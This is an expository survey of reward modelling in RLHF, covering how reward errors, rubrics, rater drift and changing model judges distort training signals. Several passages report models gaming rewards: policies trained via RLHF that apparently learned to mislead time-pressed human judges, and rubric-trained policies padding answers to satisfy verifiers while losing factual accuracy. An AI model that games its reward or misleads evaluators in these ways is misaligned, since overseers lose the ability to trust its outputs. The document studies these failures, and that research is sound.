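Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derived a formula for the effect. For a single prompt, let an answer's quality be the share of the starting policy's answers that it beats, so that quality has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Let $f$ be the function that converts quality into the reward model's score. Zhang and colleagues assume that the scores are also uniform between 0 and 1, which means that the reward model can put answers in the wrong order but can't bunch them together. They also assume that training finds the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Their Theorem 1 then states that the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, and that the trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's at a rate of

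$$W=\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}.$$

Here $q(u)$, the inverse of $f$, is the true quality of the answer that scores $u$. Training multiplies that answer's probability by $w(u)$, so $W$ is a weighted average of true quality. The divergence doesn't depend on $f$ because it involves only the scores, which have the same distribution whatever their order.

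With $\beta=0.2$, answers that score between $s$ and $t$ carry a share $(e^{5t}-e^{5s})/(e^5-1)$ of the weight. The top tenth carries $(148.4-90.0)/147.4$, or about 40%, while the bottom half carries $(12.2-1)/147.4$, or about 8%.

The harm also depends on how wrong the scores are. If the reward model merely reverses the order of the best tenth of answers, the policy still ends up writing good ones. If it confuses the worst 1% with the best 1%, the policy learns to write terrible answers. The formula gives these win rates for the two errors:

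| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | No errors | Best tenth in reverse order | Best 1% and worst 1% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 80.7% | 80.3% | 75.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 80.6% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98.0% | 91.9% | 59.0% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99.0% | 91.0% | 36.4% |

In the last column, 98% of answers have exactly the right score, yet the win rate peaks at about 81% and then drops below 50%, a small-scale example of overoptimisation. The weights in the formula depend on the reward model's scores, so the most harmful error is giving a bad answer a top score, while scoring an excellent answer too low is only a missed opportunity.

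Zhang and colleagues also calculated the win rate for a reward model that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly and misjudges the rest. As the divergence grew, this win rate quickly approached the best possible one. When the model ranked the best 40% correctly, its win rate was close to optimal even in the worst case they considered. These examples assume that no bad answer scores among the best, which is hard to achieve in practice.

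The least realistic assumption is that the score depends on quality alone. A real reward model may give two equally good answers different scores because one is longer. The formula still holds if $q(u)$ stands for the average quality of all answers that score $u$.

### Better examples at the top

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from each prompt alone. The researchers then showed it pairs of answers and had it revise the rubric to tell the two answers in a pair apart. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "great and diverse" ones from a wider group of strong models. When the researchers used four pairs, the pair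 in each round was the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric.

They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare each trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won.

| Rubrics revised on | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
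|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Great pairs beat good ones in every column, though by only 0.3 points on LMArena prompts. In longer training runs on health and finance, the models with unrevised rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those with the most refined rubrics held their gains for much longer.

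The rubrics' accuracy mostly fits the theory. On pairs of strong answers, agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% with the unrevised rubrics to 49.2% with four great pairs. (The figures are below 50% because ties count as errors.) On pairs of weak answers, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. But adding diversity raised win rates while lowering accuracy on strong pairs to 47.9%, so accuracy on those pairs can't explain that gain.

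GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that the source of the reward and the final judge would not differ in their preferences. The win rates therefore show how well a rubric captured GPT-4.1's preferences, but not whether any judge could recognise the best answers.

### How much one comparison reveals

An exam has a ceiling when even moderately able students get every question right, because their marks no longer separate them from the best students. A judge has similar trouble telling two answers apart when both pass every check the judge can make.

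The two-parameter model lets us work out the cost. Suppose a judge with discrimination $a$ prefers the better of two answers at a rate of $p=\sigma(ad)$, where $d$ is the difference in quality. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, is the squared slope of $p$ divided by the variance of a single label:

$$I=\frac{\big(a\,p(1-p)\big)^2}{p(1-p)}=a^2p(1-p).$$

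With $n$ independent labels, the standard error of the estimated difference is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. For two answers that differ by 0.5, a standard error of 0.2 requires a total information of 25:

| Discrimination $a$ | Preference rate $p$ | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.235 | about 106 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.062 | about 406 |
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.010 | about 2,506 |

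Halving how sharply judges discriminate between answers roughly quadruples the number of labels needed for the same precision. If judges discriminate less sharply among the best answers, a fixed labelling budget gives the least precise rewards for those answers, whose rewards carry the most weight in training.

Answers of nearly equal quality pose a milder problem. If the judge is sharp, comparing them gives as much information as a comparison can, since $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%. Finding out which is better still takes many labels. With $a=1$, the estimated difference reaches twice its standard error after about 20 labels if the answers differ by 1, and after about 1,600 if they differ by 0.1. But choosing the worse answer does little harm when the two are nearly equal. Individual labels can be extremely noisy in such cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that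 raters' scores for identical content ranged from one end of the scale to the other. Collecting more labels averages out this kind of noise.

### Flaws that more labels won't reveal

More labels don't help when judges cannot see the flaw that makes one answer worse. Suppose judges prefer the first answer with probability $\sigma(ad+b)$, where $d$ is how much better it is than the second, $a$ is how strongly judges respond to that difference, and $b$ is how much more convincing the first answer looks than its quality warrants. If a subtle error makes the first answer worse by 2 ($d=-2$), $a=0.2$, and its polish gives $b=0.8$, then 60% of labels favour the flawed answer. Ten thousand labels would be enough to estimate that rate to within about one percentage point, but the reward model would still score the flawed answer 0.4 higher.

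The same applies to voting. If five judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 judges, it is right 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 2%.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, provide data on how much voting helps people in practice. They collected three to five crowdworker answers per question on nine sets of questions. The results below are a selection from the test data.

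| Task | Individual accuracy (%) | Majority accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions needing web search (FACTS Search) | 58.5 | 69.4 |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 51.5 | 61.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 38.3 | 44.3 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Deception (Hidden Agenda) | 77.8 | 83.3 |
| Deception (Web of Lies) | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | 43.8 | 42.2 |

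Voting added about 10 points when people could find the answer in a text or on the web, but only 3 on the expert questions. It added nothing on two of the three deception tasks, though each of those had only about 60 test questions. These tasks have right answers and several possible wrong ones, so the figures don't translate directly into preference rates. Still, they suggest that buying more labels from the same people helps much more for some kinds of prompt than for others.

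### People judging answers they can't fully check

Training may also make flaws harder to see. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models of that period to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved of their work more often. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% of the answers about passages before training and 65% after training with a reward model built for the task. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model's programs were harder to read, but they passed the few simple tests that the judges wrote.

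Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in this experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the passage. They repeated the training in one setting with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study.

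The original result is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence about what happens when the reward can't detect whether an answer is correct. The policy could raise such a reward only by sounding more convincing. The human judges did have the passage, but they had little time to read it and accepted more of the policy's errors.

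More recent studies have tested whether AI assistance can help people see what they would otherwise miss. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked crowdworkers to fact-check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI model with a search engine 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right more often than the model (71.3% to 60.5%). Using the human majority for those sentences and the model for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

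On these difficult sentences, workers' accuracy depended heavily on the kind of assistance they received. Seeing only the model's search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right but significantly lowered it where the verdict was wrong. Labels collected with the reasoning and verdict shown therefore partly reproduce the model's mistakes, and collecting more labels the same way would not remove them.

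In a later round, the workers had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered it. A method that improves judges' accuracy at one time may need retesting a few months later.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

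In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and try to expose each other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this and related methods with 507 people, who chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a substantial improvement but still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Talking to a single copy that argued for one side did not help. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, at 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Language models gained less consistently as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

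*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers one explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved programming or logic problems, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. These results suggest that assistance works when it gives the judge something to check and the judge checks it. This rule is tentative because it rests on only five combinations, but it agrees with the results on human fact-checkers.

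### Rubrics and how policies exploit them

A rubric can also be refined to separate answers that had scored the same. In one of Zhang and colleagues' medical examples, two great answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied under the original rubric. After comparing them, GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met. Such a criterion applies equally to answers from any model. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on 5,000 additional answers from other models, it did not guide the policy any better. Other teams have succeeded with far larger datasets.

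Comparing actual answers seems to be important. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-8B write a rubric from each prompt alone and then use it to judge the candidate answers. The model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% without a rubric to 50.6% with one. The most common faults in a sample of failures were missing criteria (34%) and rigid or irrelevant criteria (24%). A rubric written before anyone has seen the answers easily misses what distinguishes them. The accuracy of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed little when it used its own rubrics.

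Even a sensible rubric can become a poor target for training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts. Three of the researchers also worked on *Chasing the Tail*. During training, one language model, the verifier, decided which criteria each answer met. Three stronger models then checked its decisions. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and measured the share, by weight, that all three stronger models rejected.

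With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely touched on the right topic.

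Much of the problem lay in the rubrics, so a better verifier did not solve it. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

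Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults such as false statements. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoiding criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. A long answer can therefore meet many inclusion criteria while adding errors that no criterion penalises.

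This explanation is plausible but untested, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. The judges without rubrics were also language models, and they were instructed to rate conciseness and watch closely for false claims, which may have lowered the scores of long answers. Even so, a loss of 0.85 points for factual correctness is hard to explain as a matter of taste.

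The findings also affect how far to trust some of the earlier evidence for rubrics. Zhang and colleagues reported that their best rubrics raised scores from 0.30 to 0.35 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. But HealthBench puts 76% of its weight on inclusion. Training raised the HealthBench score of Mahmoud and colleagues' model from 0.21 to 0.31, but judges without a rubric rated its answers to the same prompts slightly worse overall than the original model's (4.41 against 4.64).

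Zhang and colleagues' win rates are stronger evidence, because they come from GPT-4.1's comparisons of whole answers. The two studies' results may differ because Qwen3-8B-Base began as a much weaker assistant, winning only 4% to 11% of its comparisons, and so had more to gain from covering the right points. Once a policy covers those points, further progress depends more on avoiding faults. Comparing pairs of the policy's newest answers could suggest criteria for those faults, but only if the judge can recognize them.

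## When the judge's standard moves

Rater drift, unlike distribution shift, is a change in how raters judge the same answer over time. Measuring it requires raters to judge the same answers more than once, but Meta's figures lack these repeated judgments because the later annotators did not relabel the earlier answers.

A rater's standard can also shift within a single session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during annotation distort preference labels and, through them, the reward model. Developers can limit that problem by mixing answers from different policies within each session. Drift over months is harder to avoid because it coincides with the release of new models.

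### Votes on models that never changed

The best evidence on long-run drift comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two language models whose names are hidden until after the vote. Visitors can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs in which both models were fixed versions, meaning dated releases such as gpt-4-0613 or models with published weights. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

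They assume that a voter sees two answers of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and has a minimum acceptable quality $r$. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a,q_b)<r.$$

Suppose two answers have qualities 5 and 4. A voter with a minimum of 3 picks the first answer. If the minimum rises to 6, the same voter rejects both but still thinks the first is better.

To measure the change, Chen and colleagues fitted a regression in which each pair of models has its own baseline:

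$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt}=\alpha_p+\beta t+\varepsilon_{ipt}.$$

The left side is 1 if vote $i$ on pair $p$ was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, and $t$ counts months. The baseline $\alpha_p$ accounts for how good the two models are, so $\beta$ depends only on how verdicts on the same pair changed. The estimate of $\beta$ was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), compared with an average "both are bad" share of 17.1%. In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes, it was 1.91 points a month.

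The trend also shows up without a regression. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Across the whole site, however, the share hardly moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the expected score of a typical August model against a typical May one was about 78%. A developer who tracked only this rejection rate would have seen no progress.

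The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one answer over the other, while ties stayed level. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval allows a total change of at most 1.9 points in either direction, over a period when "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level.

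### Did the judges change?

The trend also appears among returning voters, which suggests that a change in who votes did not cause it. Among 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.90 points a month. When Chen and colleagues compared the same identifier's votes on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes.

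Newcomers were stricter too. For each month later that people arrived, they were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers on their first recorded vote. They had probably raised their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using other AI products. Seeing a strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, so standards seem to move gradually.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the prompts, the way companies served the models, or the website's design could explain the rise:

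| Votes or method | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes on fixed models | 1.71 |
| Adjusting for prompt language, code, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Both models are dated OpenAI or Anthropic releases | 1.41 |
| Both models have published weights | 2.12 |
| Both models kept a stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between major redesigns of the voting page | 2.61 |
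| Only changes between any edits to the page | 1.03 |
| Leaving out the last week, when traffic surged | 1.56 |

Harder prompts remain the most serious alternative explanation for the trend. The public log contains no prompts or answers, only broad tags for features such as complexity. People who learn what AI can do may ask harder questions that carry the same tags, and tracking the same voter over time doesn't rule this out. For prompts that recurred often, the estimate was similar (1.61) but too imprecise to exclude zero. The recorded prompt features explain 2% of the variation in votes. Chen and colleagues calculate that prompt features would have to explain about 23% to remove the trend, if the unrecorded features were as closely tied to the date as the recorded ones.

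Companies may also have changed how they served some "fixed" models. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models for stable answer length. Only 8 passed, and the trend among those was smaller. That comparison covers different models and months, but it is a reason to treat 1.71 as an uncertain estimate of how much the judges changed.

A rising standard is still the most plausible explanation for most of the trend. The votes can't show whether people demanded more or noticed more flaws. Nor can they show that better models caused the change, since the average quality of models on the site rose almost exactly in step with time. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one identifier may cover several people. The votes also end in August 2024, so we can't tell from them whether standards have kept rising with the much stronger models released since.

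### Removing the drift with frozen pairs

Whatever its cause, most of the drift was common to all models, so it could be subtracted. For each model, Chen and colleagues took the frozen pairs that did not include it and estimated how much higher or lower the rejection rate was in each calendar month. They subtracted these month effects from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. If rejections rose by 8 points on the other pairs and 9 on the model's own, only 1 point could be attributed to something particular to that model.

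The correction was tested on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. Before the correction, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that those 17 had become worse. The correction cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

This is good evidence that the correction works, but it doesn't show that the judges caused the drift. Harder prompts would also have raised rejections on every pair, and the same subtraction would have removed that increase. Chen and colleagues note that fixed prompts with fixed answers would be a stricter reference than fixed models answering new prompts.

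Without a fixed reference, ratings cannot show whether the judge's standard has changed or the work being judged has. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses reviewers' ratings of an AI agent, points out that a drift shared by all reviewers looks exactly like a change in the agent. Having two reviewers rate the same work reveals differences between them, but not a shared drift.

A developer may not want to remove all the drift. If people now need more from an AI system, a standard from 2023 is a poor guide to what satisfies them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the adjusted and unadjusted figures together.

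### What drift does to training labels

An accept-or-reject label means different things in different years. The fourteen pairs' rejection rates give a rough estimate of the size of this change. They rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, an increase of 0.5 in the log-odds of rejection. If the same shift applied to labels on single answers, two equally good answers, one labelled early and one late, would appear to differ in reward by 0.5, which predicts a 62% win rate for the one labelled earlier. The early and late votes on these pairs were only about five months apart on average.

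Ratings have the same weakness, and pooling them across time can bias a reward model as well as add noise. Suppose annotators give an old policy's answers an average of 5 out of 7. A year later they have become 1.5 points stricter, and they give a better policy's answers 4.5 when they would once have given them 6. A reward model trained on both sets would learn that whatever distinguishes the newer answers makes them worse. More ratings wouldn't help, because the date and the style of the answers change together.

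Preference labels avoid this problem if the standard rises equally for both answers, because the change cancels out, as a prompt's offset does. Developers can therefore pool preference labels from different years more safely than ratings. But the Arena result is an average over many pairs, so opposite changes in different pairs could have cancelled out. It also measures how often the generally stronger model won, which might not change even if judges came to value different things.

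When judges' standards drift, the share of comparisons in which they pick a winner can change. On Arena in 2024, that share fell by 1.96 percentage points a month. A developer who discarded the other votes would have lost more of the data each month, mostly on prompts where neither model did well. Developers could keep those comparisons by requiring every judge to pick the better answer and asking separately whether each answer is acceptable.

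Preference labels record which of two answers is better, so a general rise in the judge's standard affects them less. Acceptability still matters because these comparisons can't show whether either answer is good enough. Acceptability labels could show that, but they shift as the judge's standard changes.

### Adding the rater to the Rasch model

Exam boards have long had to combine marks from strict and lenient examiners. Many use a model that John Linacre published in 1989, the many-facet Rasch model, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls one of the most widely used for such assessments. It adds the rater to the Rasch model of a person answering a question. For ratings in ordered categories, such as 1 to 7, it states that

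$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_k.$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ places answer $n$ in category $k$ rather than the category below on criterion $i$. The answer's quality is $\theta_n$, and $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion. The rater's severity is $\rho_j$, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to move up into category $k$. If there is one criterion with two categories, reject and accept, and we set the remaining constants to zero, the chance of acceptance is $\sigma(\theta_n-\rho_j)$. A strict rater therefore lowers the chance of acceptance in the same way that a difficult exam question lowers the chance of a correct answer.

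Suppose Ana and Ben both judge the same batch of an old policy's answers, all about equally good. Ana accepts 73% and Ben accepts 50%. The log-odds of acceptance are 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, so Ben's severity is 1 higher. Ben alone then judges the new policy's answers and accepts 62%, which is a log-odds of 0.5. The new policy looks worse if we compare this 62% with Ana's 73% for the old policy. But adding back Ben's extra severity gives a log-odds of 1.5, so Ana would have accepted about 82% of the new answers, and the new policy is better.

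The correction depends on the batch that both of them judged. If Ana had seen only old answers and Ben only new ones, we couldn't tell from the data whether Ben was strict and his answers were good, or he was lenient and they were poor. To correct for drift, we can treat Ben in January and Ben in June as two raters, provided he judges some of the same answers both times. The usual versions of the model don't do this. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* criticises them for assuming that a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order in which they rate.

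*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that raters of different severity should give the same comment different ratings. The model relies less on agreement between raters than on each rater being consistent, so that one number describes their severity well.

### Corrections to human ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to an early RLHF dataset from OpenAI. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of news articles from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four seven-point scales. The analysis accounted for rater severity and for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. Before the correction, T5, which had not been trained with human feedback, had the highest average rating among the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback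 ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

The raters' severity probably doesn't explain such a large change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately to each source, because they couldn't estimate a joint version. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so differences between them may not reflect quality. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and it is more useful for finding unusual raters than for identifying which model wrote the best summaries.

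A rater may also be strict about some questions and lenient about others. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, reviewers differed in severity on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly differed when they only had to record an event, such as whether a video froze. Drift in reviewers' standards should therefore matter less where a criterion can be based on an event.

### Model judges as raters

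A language model judge can be much more lenient or severe than a person. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average scores of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points, yet every judge's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change their correlation with human scores, so a developer who chose a judge by that correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

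On four sets of English essays, the most lenient and most severe of 11 models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with only two raters exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' were still 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'.

A judge's severity also depends on what it is judging. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on a hate-speech scale set by human ratings. All nine flagged comments as hateful more readily than the median person. They applied the general label "hate speech" especially readily, but were mostly reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52). Reversing the order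 of the questions nearly halved the odds that one model, GPT-OSS 120B, would move up to a more hateful category.

Correcting for severity doesn't show which individual judgments to trust. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the many-facet model separately to ratings of news summaries by humans and by 17 model judges. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated moderately, at 0.37. The researchers also estimated how hard each case was to judge from how far its ratings departed from the fitted model's predictions, and these estimates correlated at only 0.145 between the groups. The model judges more often had difficulty checking whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people more often had difficulty judging its coherence.

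### A new version is a new judge

A developer who replaces a model judge with its successor may abruptly change the standard. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same Brazilian essays. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average.

| Old and new judge | Old judge | New judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
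| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 |

(Sunkavalli calculated the changes before rounding.) All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they did not all go in the same direction. Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a project would have lowered scores by 133 points with no change in the essays. In simulations, giving each version its own correction, based on 100 human-scored essays, reduced that false decline to 0.1 points on average.

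The same kind of correction helped less with individual scores. Removing each judge's average offset reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160, because the judges' scores for particular essays still differed from people's. Scoring an essay repeatedly with the same judge made the average more stable but no closer to the human score.

A single severity term also fails when a judge is lenient towards weak work and strict towards strong work. Sunkavalli found this pattern in two of the four English sets, the reverse in one, and neither in the other. A judge with this pattern scores good and bad answers too close together, and correcting every score by the same amount doesn't widen the gap.

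The judges in that study ran on a hosted service, so changes in the service itself could have contributed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by fixing the weights of three pairs of open models, which scored a fixed set of machine learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score as

$$s=g(w\cdot z+b),$$

where $z$ contains the judge's assessments of features such as soundness and novelty, $w$ the weight it gives each one, $b$ an overall offset, and $g$ the conversion to a score. If only $b$ changes, the order of the proposals stays the same and a severity correction works. If $w$ changes, two proposals that used to have the same score can get different ones, so no formula applied to the old scores can predict the new ones. If $g$ becomes nearly flat, almost everything gets the same score and there is little left to correct.

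Each pair mainly showed one of these failures. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference between them was mostly a change in offset. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals (by 0.80 standard deviations) but more lenient on strong ones (by 0.43), so no single severity adjustment could reconcile them. Mistral Small 3.2's final scores were no longer useful because it gave 93% of proposals the same one. But it still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still helped separate good proposals from flawed ones.

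Even for Qwen, correcting the average did not restore the old ranking. The rank correlation between the two versions' scores was 0.61, lower than when either version scored the same proposals twice. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap between their scores, which suggests that a difference in knowledge wasn't the main cause.

Newer judges aren't reliably stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on a small test set and 0.73 on a larger one, but the newer Qwen judge was more lenient than its predecessor. A developer therefore has to measure each change on a fixed set of answers, and can use that measurement to trigger an automatic alarm.

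Keeping the old judge avoids the change in standard, but it isn't always possible. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew his access to Claude Sonnet 4. An open-weights judge avoids that problem, but after several years it may be too weak to tell a newer policy's best answers apart.

Asking a model judge for preferences instead of scores removes a constant offset, as it does with human judges, but other instabilities remain. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no reliable difference in accuracy between consecutive releases of the MiniMax model. Yet the newest release they tested, M2.7, changed its verdict on 14.7% of pairs when they swapped the order of the two answers. Two versions with the same accuracy can also make mistakes on different pairs. A developer who changes judges should therefore have both versions label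 a shared set of pairs in both orders, and compare individual verdicts as well as overall accuracy.

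## Item parameter drift and how tests detect it

Exam boards can test new students on old questions, just as developers can test a new judge on old answers. If this year's students do better on those questions than last year's did, they have probably learned more. But an unchanged question can also become easier for students who have learned no more than last year's.

O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2013), in *How much item drift is too much?*, illustrate this with an imaginary medical exam that includes the same question about HIV in 1986 and 1992. In 1986 the question tests an obscure point of immunology. By 1992 HIV is in the news, and a candidate who knows much less immunology can answer it.

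Item parameter drift is psychometricians' term for a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination for people of the same ability. The statistician Harvey Goldstein defined it in 1983 as a "differential" change, according to Liaw's *Stability of Item Parameters in Equating Items* (2012). By that definition, an item drifts only if it changes relative to other items. *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift* (Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger, 1988) demonstrated such changes in ten years of data from the College Board's physics test. Some items became steadily harder and others steadily easier, depending on their content, as American schools changed their emphasis in physics. The items' discrimination showed no sign of drift.

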